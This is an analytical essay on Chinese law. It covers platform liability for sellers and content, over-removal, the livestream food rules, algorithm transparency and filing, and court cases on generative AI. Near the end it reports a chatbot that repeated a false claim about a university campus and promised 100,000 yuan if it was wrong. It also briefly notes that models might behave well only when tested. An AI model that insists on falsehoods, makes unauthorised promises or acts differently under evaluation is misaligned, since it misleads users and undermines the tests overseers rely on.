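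A gatekeeper with no real control should not normally be liable, but Wan Ke argued in 2011, as Liu reports, that a monopolist should be liable even then because it profits from the wrong. The sums can become large. Xiao Feng's *信息利益视野下电商平台消费者保护责任立法的完善* ("Improving E-commerce Platforms' Liability for Consumer Protection", 2022) considers a platform that did not cause the consumer's loss but could not supply the seller's details afterwards. If its causal share is zero, making it pay the loss raises its burden to one. Adding punitive damages, which are three times the price for fraud and can be ten times for unsafe food, raises it to four or eleven. Xiao still wants platforms to pay consumers these sums, but would let platforms that were not at fault reclaim the full amount from the seller.

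Feng Hui (2024) takes a broader approach in *功能主义、超越类型化与平台社会责任* ("Functionalism, Beyond Typology and Platform Social Responsibility"), starting from what platforms do rather than sorting their responsibilities into types. Feng argues that platforms distribute gains and regulate conduct, and that they should distribute fairly among sellers, gig workers and consumers and regulate in a way that is neutral, reasonable and open to remedy. Feng wants these duties carried out through legislation, public policy and both public and private enforcement, which goes beyond the voluntary efforts that companies usually call social responsibility. However, the principles are vague. For example, they would require a platform to split delivery fees fairly with couriers, but they don't specify what split a court should order.

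### Article 38 of the E-Commerce Law

When legislators drafted Article 38, they had to turn "matching responsibility" into a rule about money. The first paragraph makes a platform jointly liable with a seller if it knew, or should have known, that the goods were unsafe or otherwise harmed consumers' rights, and did not take necessary measures. The second paragraph, on goods and services that affect life and health, was more controversial. It applies when a platform has failed to check a seller's qualifications or to protect consumers' safety, and a consumer is hurt.

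The June 2018 draft made the platform jointly liable here too. Some legislators, departments and platforms complained that this was too heavy, and the late August draft changed it to "corresponding supplementary" liability. Critics then objected that the change was too lenient on platforms. On 31 August, the Standing Committee passed the law without the word "supplementary", leaving only "corresponding liability" (相应的责任).

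Suppose Mr Wu buys a gas heater on a platform that never checked the seller's qualifications. The heater injures him, causing losses of 100,000 yuan, but the seller has only 20,000 left.

- Under joint liability, Wu can claim all 100,000 from the platform, which then has to pursue the seller.
- Under supplementary liability, he must first collect the 20,000 from the seller. The platform then pays some or all of the missing 80,000, depending on its fault.
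- Under "corresponding" liability, the court has to work out what the word means. Xiao and several others read it as a share proportionate to fault. If the platform was 30 per cent at fault, it pays 30,000 and Wu ends up with 50,000.

The compromise left the decision to judges, and not all of them have read the word as Xiao does. In a Shenzhen case he cites, the freight-hailing app Huolala had failed to check a driver who had no professional certificate and whose vehicle had no operating permit. The court held Huolala jointly liable with the driver, although legislators had removed joint liability from the draft.

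Consumers seldom do that well. Xiao examined 102 selected cases under the E-Commerce Law and the older consumer and food safety statutes, and consumers won against the platform in eleven:

| Ground of the claim | Cases | Consumer won |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own fault helped cause the harm | 13 | 5, of which 4 concerned the platform's own sales |
| The platform did not check the seller or take necessary measures | 67 | 4 |
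| The platform could not supply the seller's details | 22 | 2 |

These figures do not give a success rate for all claims, because Xiao chose mostly appeals and retrials, where the dispute was sharpest, and only 28 cases came from his search for Article 38. A consumer who loses against the platform may still recover from the seller. Even so, claims against the platform succeeded in only seven of the 98 cases that did not concern its own sales.

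He attributes this mainly to how courts decide what a platform knew. The statutes cover platforms that "should have known", but judges usually ask whether the consumer in the case had complained to the platform. In one case a buyer received fake red coral sold under the label "Tmall authentic". The first court found that Tmall, Alibaba's site for brand shops, must have known, since it had not checked the goods under its own authenticity rules. The higher courts reversed because the seller had made the promise of authenticity and the buyer had not proved that Tmall knew.

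Xiao would count earlier complaints from other customers and findings by regulators as knowledge on the platform's part. He would also require platforms to check unprompted for problems such as missing licences and safety certificates. This seems right for licences, because a platform can compare them with official records. The requirement also suggests that platforms in China answer for others mainly to regulators, and much less often to the people harmed.

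### What the state cannot do

The most widely supported claim is that the state cannot police platforms itself. Local inspectors can visit the shops in their district, Liu argues, but a single platform may host millions of sellers, and he calls supervising them directly a fairy tale. He also thinks it is historically natural for the state to hand this work to platforms, citing Marx on the state's functions eventually passing to society. Most critics can accept his practical point without accepting the historical one.

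Administrative lawyers call the technique the third-party obligation (第三方义务). In Gao Qinwei's 2014 account, which Liu adopts, the state deals with a possible wrongdoer and a possible victim by imposing a duty on a third party. Banks, for example, must report suspicious transfers but receive no police powers. In Kong's similar account of platforms, Chinese statutes oblige them to control content but give them no administrative authority to do so, and their authority over users comes from the terms of service.

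Critics accept that platforms can search faster than any ministry, but policing also requires deciding whether what the search found is illegal. A rumour, for example, is unlawful only if it is false and disturbs social order, and Kong thinks a company's reviewers are badly placed to judge that. As an example of a mistake, he cites a yellow typhoon warning that the national weather service posted on Weibo. The post disappeared because "yellow" is slang for pornography.

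Platforms also do not always use the capacity they have. Only a state investigation exposed the "ghost takeout" shops, although the platforms held the sellers' documents and earned money on the orders. Inspectors could not have checked every shop themselves, and the platforms did not reliably do it for them.

### Over-removal and the escape from public law

Even if platforms are powerful, profitable and better placed than the state, they may not police fairly. Kong's main objection is about their incentives. If a platform wrongly deletes a lawful post, the user loses something but the platform loses almost nothing. If it leaves up an unlawful post, it risks a heavy fine or suspension. So the platform deletes whenever it is in doubt.

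Kong found signs of this in WeChat's terms for public accounts, which listed twelve kinds of forbidden content. Eight matched the State Council's measures of 2000. The other four went further, and one of them forbade anything contrary to "seven bottom lines" that include the national interest and social morality. Officials had written those lines as general principles for users of messaging apps, but WeChat made them grounds for deleting content.

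Complaints have the same effect. Ms Li, the dentist, had to send the video site evidence, and the user could answer her. But someone who reports a post as harmful to public order needs no proof and faces no penalty for being wrong, and the author may never see the complaint. After a complaint, the platform can no longer say it had not discovered the post.

Zhao Peng, whose 2016 article on private censorship Kong draws on, also worried that if human reviewers had to check everything, platforms would become slower and more expensive, and those with the richest content would have a reason to innovate less.

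Kong then asks what the deleted user can do. An agency that punishes someone must give reasons, hear the person's defence and, if sued, prove that it acted lawfully. A platform that bans the same person for the same post is exercising a contractual right, so the user must prove that the platform breached terms it wrote itself. In one case that Liu criticises, a Hangzhou company permanently banned a player from an online game without notice. The appeal court saw nothing improper because the parties had never agreed to require notice. Kong calls this escaping the constraints of public law. The state has broken no procedural rule because it did not punish anyone, and those rules do not bind the platform.

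### The 2026 rules on livestreamed food

The clearest recent example is the State Administration for Market Regulation's rules for selling food by livestream, in force since 20 March 2026. *Regulating the Regulators* (Lu 2026) compares platforms' duties under these rules with the work of a food regulator and finds that they match closely. Platforms in effect license sellers by checking their permits, refusing those without one and updating the files twice a year. They also inspect sellers, using automated systems that must monitor continuously, whereas government inspectors rely on random spot checks. They write checklists that turn the general statute into working standards, and they punish violations with penalties that escalate from warnings and reduced traffic to account closure and blacklisting.

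Yet the rules treat all of this as the company's own responsibility. If an agency revokes a food seller's licence, it must give reasons, and the seller can request a hearing and sue the agency. If a platform blacklists the seller, which may end the business just as surely, the rules provide none of these protections. They set out platforms' duties to the state in detail but hardly mention duties to the people platforms punish. They also let regulators use platforms' monitoring records as evidence in penalty cases, although sellers cannot examine the system that produced them.

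Lu illustrates the problem with complaints from merchants. A Douyin seller of decorative stickers said the platform closed the shop and froze its money for selling counterfeit lighters, based on a customer's photograph. A Kuaishou seller reported losing credit points after a malicious review and finding no way to object. The stories come from a website that collects complaints, so they give only the merchants' side. They also predate the rules, so they show how platforms were already behaving when regulators gave them more to enforce.

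Lu also exaggerates in saying that civil law offers sellers no relief. Liu found a Shanghai court that rejected a penalty because the platform had not proved that the user's "likes" disrupted anything, and another that criticised a platform for not telling a merchant what it had done wrong or how long the restriction would last. But such judgments are scarce, and merchants cannot rely on them.

### Proposals and replies

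Most of the critics would still have platforms do the policing, but would change how they do it. Kong wants to return to the wording of the 2000 measures, under which platforms had to act only on content that was *obviously* unlawful. Platforms would run reasonable screening technology, and regulators could not treat a missed post as proof of a breach. Doubtful cases would go to the authorities. Liu would require platforms to publish their rules, consult users, give notice, listen to the accused, explain serious penalties and offer an appeal. Platforms would also have to hold something like a hearing before imposing the harshest penalties, such as a permanent ban. He also wants courts to examine whether a penalty was proportionate.

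Other scholars prefer supervision of the system as a whole. Huang Wenyi and Sun Zheyue (2024), in *论互联网平台治理的元规制进路* ("The Meta-Regulation Approach to Platform Governance"), would have the state regulate how platforms regulate themselves. *平台规则的合法性控制* ("Controlling the Legality of Platform Rules"), an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, suggests that platforms file their rules with the administration, as ministries file theirs with higher bodies.

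The objection in principle comes from Liu Airu (2024), in *网络平台行为规制中的基本权利私人间效力论之否定* ("Against Applying Fundamental Rights between Private Parties on Platforms"). Some reformers rely on German theories under which constitutional rights also affect relations between private parties. Liu Airu argues that applying the rights this way devalues them and makes ordinary law unpredictable, and that the Constitution does not bind platforms and should not. This is a serious problem for a judge who wants to strike down a ban on constitutional grounds, but much less of one for Kong, who asks the legislature to write the protections into ordinary statutes.

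When a user challenged Taobao's restrictions on his account, a court in Foshan checked whether the platform's rules were lawful but left users to judge whether those rules were reasonable. Liu Quan objects that individual users are too weak and scattered for their opinion to discipline a platform. Zhou Hui (2024), in *双重秩序视角下的网络平台监管及其制度完善* ("Platform Supervision from the Perspective of Dual Orders"), takes a middle position. Zhou accepts that platforms hold private power but wants the state to be cautious about adjusting the order that platforms create for themselves.

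In food safety, the strongest reply is that platforms must act quickly, because a seller may keep selling spoiled meat while the platform holds a hearing. Lu answers this by separating detection from punishment. Software could halt a suspicious sale at once, without a hearing. A qualified person would have to review the case and send the seller written reasons only before a heavy sanction, such as closing the shop. The European Union already requires platforms to give reasons and to involve staff in deciding complaints, but it does not require them to monitor everything.

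Kong does not resolve a harder problem with his proposal. If platforms handle only the obvious cases and send the doubtful ones to the authorities, officials will still have to decide the doubtful cases, even though their limited capacity was the justification for relying on platforms.

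## Algorithm accountability: disclosure, explanation and answering for results

Reviewers on a large platform decide which posts to delete, but software selects which of the remaining posts users see. Other software sets couriers' delivery times or rejects loan applications. Chinese lawyers discuss how to control such systems as algorithm accountability (算法问责), and they often fail to distinguish three duties a company might have.

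Suppose Mr Gao, who owns a noodle shop, asks an online lender for 50,000 yuan. The lender's software starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 3 for each year in business and subtracts 6 for each late repayment in the past year. Anyone with at least 55 points gets the loan. Gao's shop has been open for four years and he has repaid late twice in the past year, so he scores 50 and the software refuses him.

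- The lender could disclose how the system works, by publishing the formula or at least the factors in it.
- It could explain the decision to Gao, by telling him that with one late repayment instead of two he would have scored 56.
- It could answer for the result. If one of the late repayments was the lender's own bookkeeping error, it would have to correct the decision, and perhaps compensate him or pay a fine.

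A lender can disclose its formula, explain a decision or answer for the result without doing the other two. It can pay Gao for the error and keep its formula secret, or publish the formula without telling him what it has on record about him.

A 2020 magazine article brought algorithm accountability to public attention by describing how the software that set food couriers' routes and delivery times exploited and endangered them. The article drew on research by Chinese sociologists of labour, and within a year the outcry had led to provisions on algorithms that schedule work, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024).

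### What the law requires

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law governs decisions that software makes by analysing personal data. A company must make the process transparent and the results fair, and may not offer people unreasonably different prices. If it uses personal data to push content or advertising, it must offer a version that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. When a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. Gao could probably invoke this last rule, but a viewer who wants to know why an app showed her a particular video probably could not.

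Before using personal data in this way, the company must also assess whether its purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how the processing affects people, and whether its safeguards match the risk (Article 55). China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) notes that the law does not settle whether anyone outside the company will see the assessment, or how the company should pay for damage its software causes. Wang Yegang (2022), a law professor, argues that the company should bear civil liability for the software's results because it chose to let software decide and controls those results.

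Article 12 of the 2022 algorithm rules only "encourages" transparency, whereas the regulators' guiding opinions of September 2021 and the draft rules said that algorithms "should" be transparent. Two other duties are firmer. Article 16 requires companies to tell users that they are using a recommendation algorithm and to publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. Article 17 requires a way to turn personalised recommendations off, and *算法推荐终于可关闭* ("Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off") soon reported that the question-and-answer site Zhihu and Taobao both had such a switch. The switch may change little. In a large survey, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) found that Chinese users' behaviour often contradicted their worries about algorithms, and that they weighed those worries against convenience.

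The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations* (2022) require algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover any popular news or video app. Within ten working days of launch, such a service must submit its name, form, field of application, type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Because filing follows the launch, it does not work as a licence. The legal scholar An Jincheng opened an account on the filing system and found that only company details and basic information about the algorithm were compulsory. The form marked the fields for the model and its training data "optional".

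The public sees even less, only the algorithm's name and short notes on its principles, workings, uses and purpose. Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng (2024), in *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？* ("How Can We Govern Algorithms inside a 'Black Box'?"), counted 303 published domestic entries at the end of 2023. The regulator has kept publishing new batches, so the total in 2026 must be much larger. Zhang Nan and colleagues doubt that regulators learn much from filings, because officials cannot predict from code what users will see, companies change their systems constantly, and no ministry has millions of real users to test a system on. They also write as if companies hand over complete code, which does not fit the optional fields An found, so regulators may know even less than the paper assumes.

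A government campaign can produce more disclosure than the rules do. In late 2024 the authorities began a three-month drive against filter bubbles and discriminatory pricing, and in January 2025 Douyin promised ten measures to open up its algorithms and governance, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025). A vice-president of the company denied that its recommendations create filter bubbles. In March Douyin launched a website explaining its algorithm's principles, content policies and safety mechanisms, according to Pandaily's *Douyin’s Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). The site gives Douyin's own account of its system, and readers cannot use it to check whether the system works as described.

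### The case against relying on transparency

Shen Weiwei, of China University of Political Science and Law, had made that objection before any of these rules existed. In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Algorithmic Transparency Principle"), Shen (2019) defined transparency narrowly, as a duty to disclose information such as source code, input data and results in advance, and argued that in most cases this was neither feasible nor necessary.

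Secrecy sometimes protects people. If an airport published the program that picks passengers for extra searches, a terrorist could work out how to avoid being picked. Google once published how it ranked search results, but junk websites used the information to rank higher, so Google stopped publishing it. A lender's system contains personal data and trade secrets that other laws protect. Shen accepts disclosure for voting machines, because knowing how a machine counts does not help a voter cheat.

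Even where disclosure is possible, it may not produce understanding. Judges cannot read source code. Experts can, but large systems have many parts that interact unpredictably, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time they finish. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, were amateurs at the game and could not have explained each of its moves. A company can also hide the important facts among thousands of useless pages. Shen's appeal to Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory, is weaker than it seems, because the theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program has a particular behaviour, while an auditor has to understand only one program.

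Understanding an algorithm is also not always enough to prevent problems. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, sat in openly published code for two years before anyone found it. The results also depend on where and how software is used. For example, a police officer can misuse a breath-testing device even if its code is public.

Shen would therefore put most of the effort into holding companies to account after the event, which is what "accountability" means in the article. Shen's model is the American response to file-sharing software. Courts at first considered whether a program relied on a central server, but by 2005 they were asking whether the company had helped people infringe copyright, a question that hardly required the technical details. Shen thinks transparency helps in some cases and not in others, and compares it to Dr Watson's help to Sherlock Holmes.

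Shen also draws on seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society of computer scientists, published in 2017. Under one, an organisation is responsible for its algorithm's decisions even if it cannot explain how the algorithm reached them. Others call for audits and regular testing, which Shen counts as regulation after the event. That classification is odd, because good tests can find faults before anyone is hurt. Without testing, Shen's approach offers little more than blame and compensation, which is also how Shen would deal with failures of flight software.

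### The reply: transparency in layers

An Jincheng replied in *算法透明层次论* ("The Layers of Algorithmic Transparency", 2023) that critics were treating transparency purely as a tool. If its only use is to supply evidence or improve the software, another tool can replace it. An cites Su Yu's 2020 survey of algorithm regulation as an example of this view, and a 2019 article by Zhang Linghan for early doubts about whether anyone could open a machine-learning system at all.

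An's case for transparency starts with people like Gao. Even if the lender compensates him for his loss, he still does not know what to change before he applies again. An argues that people who understand the systems around them can adapt, choose and decide whom to trust, and that a duty to give them reasons shows them respect. When a lawyer in Nanjing sued Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind its "cut a price" promotion, An read the suit as a protest against being used as a tool to recruit customers.

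Visibility also restrains companies. A court would have struggled to fit the delivery app Meituan's timing software into any existing ground of liability. Yet after the 2020 article on couriers, Meituan published information about the software and replaced its single predicted delivery time with a range. This is An's best example, but it is weak evidence for a duty to publish in advance, because journalists exposed the problem and the company disclosed under pressure.

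On feasibility, An responds that "the black box" covers very different kinds of systems. Gao's lender uses a formula that an outsider can follow, take apart and recalculate by hand. A system that combines thousands of decision trees cannot be recalculated by hand, although each tree is simple. For neural networks, researchers have developed explainable AI, a set of methods that approximate or probe a model after training. One of these methods, the counterfactual explanation, shows how changing an input affects the result. If the lender replaced its formula with a neural network, it could still rerun the model with one fewer late repayment and tell Gao whether that would have got him the loan.

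An then matches the force of each duty to its purpose and to what the technology allows:

| Duty | Force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing models that people can understand; publishing source code | Soft | The company may decline, but must say why |
| Explaining decisions; filing; impact assessment; audits | Intermediate | Procedure is strict, but the company may withhold technical detail if it gives reasons |
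| Telling people that software is making a decision | Hard | No exceptions, with serious consequences for a breach |

For the intermediate group, An borrows a rule from company law under which a firm may refuse a shareholder's request to inspect the accounts but must give its reasons within fifteen days. The lender could likewise refuse to describe its whole model to Gao, but it would have to tell him why he lost the loan. For breaches of the hard duty, An wants stronger penalties than today's modest fines. A citizen could have a government decision annulled if nobody told him that software had made it, and a company that hid the software's role or risks could face no-fault product liability.

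So neither scholar would force companies to publish source code, and both would make them answer for harm. But when a system treats someone lawfully without giving reasons, An sees a pressing legal problem and Shen does not. An's position is stronger where one decision can change a person's life, partly for a reason Shen should accept: Gao is unlikely to discover the bookkeeping error, and so to claim for it, until somebody tells him which repayments counted against him.

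### Control and capability

Holding someone accountable after the event also requires a reason for choosing that party. For Chen Bing, a competition lawyer at Nankai University, that reason is control. The user may agree to receive recommendations, but the platform controls what it pushes, how often and with what effect. In *Standardizing Platform Recommendations*, Chen therefore compares the platform to a data controller, the organisation that decides how to process personal data, and gives it "the first and primary responsibility".

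Chen's example is a copyright case. Users of ByteDance's news app Toutiao uploaded clips from *Story of Yanxi Palace*, a hit series to which the video site iQIYI held the rights, and the app's software recommended them widely. ByteDance argued that it only stored what users uploaded. The Haidian court in Beijing held that the company should have known about the clips because the series was famous and the clips were popular, even though iQIYI's warning letters had not given their addresses. The court said that even if the software could not tell what a clip showed, the company could still decide which material was eligible for recommendation and review clips that were spreading fast. It ordered ByteDance to pay 2 million yuan.

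Chen recognises that reasoning from control can justify too heavy a duty, because heavier duties give platforms more power over their users and more reason to remove too much content. Yang Yingying (2024) would limit the higher duty because recommending is still in essence a network service, and would judge each case by what a reasonable person would have done.

Another proposal, from Wang Ying's *Shutting Algorithms into a Legal Cage*, is to match regulation to the type and severity of harm. This makes sense because a bad film recommendation and a dangerous delivery deadline do not need the same supervision. Wang Ying sorts algorithmic harms into labelling, manipulation and discrimination, and finds separate provisions for each in the 2022 rules. Companies may not label users with keywords for unlawful or harmful content (Article 10), manipulate trending lists (Article 14) or lead minors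 into addiction (Article 18). They must protect couriers' pay and rest when software assigns their work (Article 20), and Article 21 forbids unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. The categories overlap, though, since a label can also be the means of manipulation.

A 2025 article in Beihang University's social science journal, *人工智能问责制的法理界定与优化路径* ("The AI Accountability System: Jurisprudential Definition and Paths to Improvement"), goes further, proposing to base responsibility on capability instead of fault and to write technical standards into law to define each company's duties. This would remove the need to find a careless decision inside a complex system. But if duties grow with a company's actual skill, a company that builds better monitoring takes on more responsibility than a rival that builds none. To avoid this, the standards would have to set duties by the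 size and risk of the service. They would also need regular revision, or companies could comply with a test that no longer measured the danger.

### Measuring a system from outside

Zhang Nan and colleagues, one of whom works for a provincial internet regulator, tried a method that requires neither the company's cooperation nor a victim. In February 2022 they opened seven accounts on each of four popular apps, two for news (J and T) and two for short videos (D and K). On each app, five accounts each posed as a person with one interest (strange stories, celebrities, food, military affairs or history) and liked, saved or commented on matching items. Two control accounts only scrolled. Each account logged in ten times over six days and viewed 30 items each time, for a total of 8,400.

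On J, the military enthusiast's account received 3 items matching that interest out of 30 at the first login and 29 at the ninth, while the mix for the control accounts stayed roughly the same. T seemed to recommend by phone instead of by account, since different accounts on one phone received much the same items. J also promoted some content regardless of an account's interests. The account that liked celebrities received 96 strange or sensational stories among its 300 items, although it had shown no interest in them.

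Zhang Nan and colleagues conclude that the apps narrow what people see. They report that matching items made up about 60 per cent of those shown in the last three logins on K and over 90 per cent on J and D. But their login-by-login figures for J add up to 361 matching items out of 450, or about 80 per cent, so the narrowing on that app is real but smaller than they state.

They accept that a test this small cannot fully assess any of the apps. Real people also have more than one interest, and nobody in the experiment looked for harmful content. Results like these show what an app serves, but not whether its makers intended it.

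On a larger scale, the method could test promises that filing cannot verify. Regulators could ask telecoms operators for large numbers of virtual phone numbers, run thousands of accounts, and see whether the "off" switch or an app's youth mode works. The researchers would also use the accounts to spot outside interference in debates on sensitive topics, so that officials could change what the app recommends. Chinese regulators therefore have reasons to want the method for both child protection and political control.

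### Harmful material that nobody chose

In a hypothetical case, a video app's software learns to recommend whatever keeps people watching. Xiaoyu, who is fourteen, watches a few dieting videos to the end, and within three weeks most of her feed promotes dangerous fasting. No engineer wrote a rule to show her these videos, and most of them break no rule on their own.

Disclosure barely helps her. The app's filing would state, truthfully, that it recommends videos according to users' interests and behaviour. An explanation is more useful because her parents could learn that the feed changed after she finished three particular videos. They could then reset it, but they would first have to notice the problem and ask.

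Xu Meng, of Wuhan University's philosophy school, argues in *在伦理之前* ("Before Ethical Thoughts") that some harms follow inevitably from built-in limits of machine learning, such as its dependence on data, and that critics are wrong to treat them as moral failures. This may clear the engineers of blame, but it doesn't settle who should deal with the consequences. People can have a duty to manage hazards they didn't create, just as a mine owner has to ventilate a mine where gas occurs naturally.

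Control answers that question clearly, because the company chose to reward watching time and can limit how much of a feed one topic fills or keep such videos away from minors. Article 18, which forbids pushing minors content that may damage their health, supports the same answer. He Lixin, Peng Kai and Liu Jingyi (2020) considered cases in which search results injure someone although no third party has done wrong. They rejected technical neutrality as an excuse, but the duty to act they propose starts when the injured person notifies the company, which would be too late for Xiaoyu.

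Capability is more helpful for deciding what the company should have done earlier. A few dozen test accounts posing as fourteen-year-olds would probably have revealed the drift within days, at trivial cost to a large company. Dong (2026), in *Mandating Proactive Algorithmic Accountability*, makes a similar argument about human trafficking on Chinese platforms. Dong would hold them responsible for failing to design and monitor their algorithms properly, because platforms can prevent the harm most cheaply and their recommendations help spread it.

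If the company had instead run such tests, corrected what it found and still missed Xiaoyu's case, making it pay because it is capable would be hard to distinguish from no-fault liability. A 2023 article in Shanghai University's social science journal, *算法错误侵害的社会化救济进路探讨* ("Socialised Relief for Harm from Algorithmic Errors"), proposes a relief fund that could pay victims of algorithmic errors without first establishing liability. Xiaoyu's family would get help sooner, but the fund would give companies little reason to test unless those with worse records paid more into it.

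### Language models

A large language model resembles Xiaoyu's feed in that its makers choose the training data and the goals, but not the individual answers. The model is harder to supervise because it writes something new each time, while a feed selects from videos that somebody could have reviewed.

An's layers are less useful for a model with billions of parameters, because nobody can follow or recalculate its computations by hand. The only methods left are those that probe the model from outside or approximate it afterwards. Counterfactuals still partly work. If a chatbot suggests a lower salary when only the name in the question changes from a man's to a woman's, the comparison shows discrimination without anyone examining the model's internals. It does not show the cause, and a slightly different question might produce a different answer.

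Huang Weiwen (2025) argues in *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Trust in Algorithms") that even good statistics about results cannot justify trust on their own, because a system with an improper aim could still produce acceptable results. In Huang's view, companies should first give users direct evidence they can judge themselves. Where that is too difficult, companies should open the system to experts, public audits and official supervision, and this indirect evidence must bear on whether the system is trustworthy. For a language model, that means asking whether the tests resemble real use and whether the model might behave well only when tested.

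Shen's approach works better when nobody can explain a model's results, since a company can answer for a result it does not understand. But it works only for harm that money or a penalty can put right, and the harms governments fear from frontier AI may be too large for that. Shen accepts that prevention should come first when it costs less than the harm, and the main objections in the 2019 article are to disclosure, not to testing. A state could therefore require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, keep the results and let independent experts repeat the tests, without demanding an explanation that nobody can give. Publishing the model itself would help mainly because outsiders could then run their own tests.

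## Fault and duty of care when a generative AI service causes harm

Shen Weiwei's proposal to hold companies responsible for results works only if courts can decide which results a company must pay for. No Chinese statute settles that for generative AI, so judges have taken much of the answer from ministry rules. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They require providers to label synthetic images, run a complaints channel and take effective steps to make their output more accurate. The Measures contain no rule on compensation, but a court can use them as evidence of what a careful provider does.

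### Ultraman and Medusa

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided a case against a generative AI service in February 2024. The claimant held the Chinese licence for Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television. The defendant ran a website that sold members access to an image generator, using a model that another company had built. The generator produced pictures of Ultraman when users asked for them, and the claimant sued for 300,000 yuan.

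The court found that the site had copied and adapted the character. That was enough for the court to order it to stop, which the site had to do by filtering users' prompts. Damages also required fault. Relying on the Measures, the court found that the site had failed to take reasonable care because it had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing other people's rights and did not label its pictures. The court awarded 10,000 yuan but refused to order the site to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the site had not trained the model.

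The lack of a complaints channel clearly hurt the claimant, who had no quick way to make the site stop. The lack of a label is a less convincing ground for finding fault, because a label would have told viewers that a machine drew the picture but would not have reduced the claimant's loss. The court counted both failures, so it seems to have checked whether the service complied with the Measures without asking whether fulfilling each duty would have prevented the loss.

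In the Hangzhou Ultraman case, the platform let users upload pictures to train small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw one character. Some users made and shared Ultraman add-ons, which others used to generate new pictures of him. The courts held that the platform had helped users infringe, because Ultraman was famous, the infringement was obvious, and the platform profited from the service without taking reasonable precautions. They did not treat the platform as the copier, since users had supplied the pictures. It had to pay 30,000 yuan, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from such rulings that more control and more commercial benefit bring a higher duty of care.

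In November 2025 a Shanghai court decided a similar dispute over Medusa, a character in the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. It appears to have held the user who made the add-on liable and cleared the platform. Medusa is much less famous than Ultraman, which may help explain the difference.

Awards of 10,000 or 30,000 yuan will not change how an AI company designs its service. The order to stop costs more, because the company has to build and maintain a filter.

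### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot app about applying to a university, and the app gave him false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the app repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an (2026) recount the case in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("The First Lawsuit over a Generative AI 'Hallucination'").

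Sources disagree about when the plaintiff lost. Ivy Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) cites a court notice of 29 December 2025 announcing that the judgment was already in effect. Parties normally have fifteen days to appeal, and neither did, so the court must have ruled by about the middle of December. The national press took up the story in January.

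The court first considered the chatbot's promise of compensation. A binding promise in Chinese law needs a declaration of intent (意思表示), an expression by which a person means to create a legal effect. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot make such a declaration or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to set or convey an offer of compensation, or otherwise indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot wrote. The user also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer. This reasoning would probably not protect a shop that programs its chatbot to tell customers the refund terms, because the shop would be using the chatbot to convey its own intention.

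Next came the standard of liability. The court held that the app was a service and not a product, so ordinary fault applied. It gave four reasons:

- A general chatbot has no specific, fixed use, and nobody can inspect its quality in the way they could inspect a kettle.
- The information it generates is not normally a high-risk activity, which the Civil Code subjects to no-fault liability.
- The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the chatbot will write.
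- No-fault liability might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The user complained of a missed chance to apply and the cost of checking facts, which are purely economic losses rather than injury or damage to his property or reputation. The court therefore could not infer that the company had acted unlawfully from the loss itself, and had to ask whether the company had breached a duty of care. The court described three such duties, which it expects to change as the technology does.

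| Duty | How demanding it is | What the company had done |
|---|---|---|
| Keep illegal and harmful content out | Strict review | Not in dispute |
| Warn users that answers may be wrong | The warning must be conspicuous, and the provider must add one at the right moment for questions that affect personal or property safety | Put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen |
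| Make answers reasonably reliable | Measures common in the industry, and more for health, counselling or emotional companionship | Used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers, and other safeguards |

The court found no fault. The user also offered no evidence of a loss, and the false answer had not materially influenced his decision about where to apply, so he would have lost even if the company had been careless. The judgment therefore supports AI companies less than its publicity suggests. The CTILS article describes what would happen if a hallucination led to a child's death as an open question.

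Cheng Xiao, a civil-law professor at Tsinghua University, praised the judgment in a comment printed with Song and Wu's report. He argues that a provider has a duty of means for accuracy, so it owes users only reasonable efforts, but a duty of result for illegal content, so it is at fault if the model generates any. For illegal content, that is close to no-fault liability. The provider would be at fault even if a user had spent three days tricking a well-defended chatbot into producing the content. The court's "strict review" need not go that far, since a company can review strictly and still miss something.

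### The Supreme People's Court's Opinions

The 2026 Opinions made the Hangzhou court's starting point national policy. Article 3 of the Opinions directs courts to apply Article 1165, paragraph 1, of the Civil Code, the ordinary fault rule, unless a statute provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. It then lists what a judge should weigh:

- the setting in which someone used the AI, and how autonomous the system was;
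- how transparent the technology and the information about it were;
- the potential risks and how far they could spread;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

In the Chinese text, foresight and control are tests for the user, while developers and providers are judged on their precautions. English summaries often merge the last two items and apply foresight and control to every party. Control still matters for developers and providers because, under Article 2, courts are to divide responsibility according to the differences between general and specialised models and between open and closed ones, including how far their risks spread and who can control them.

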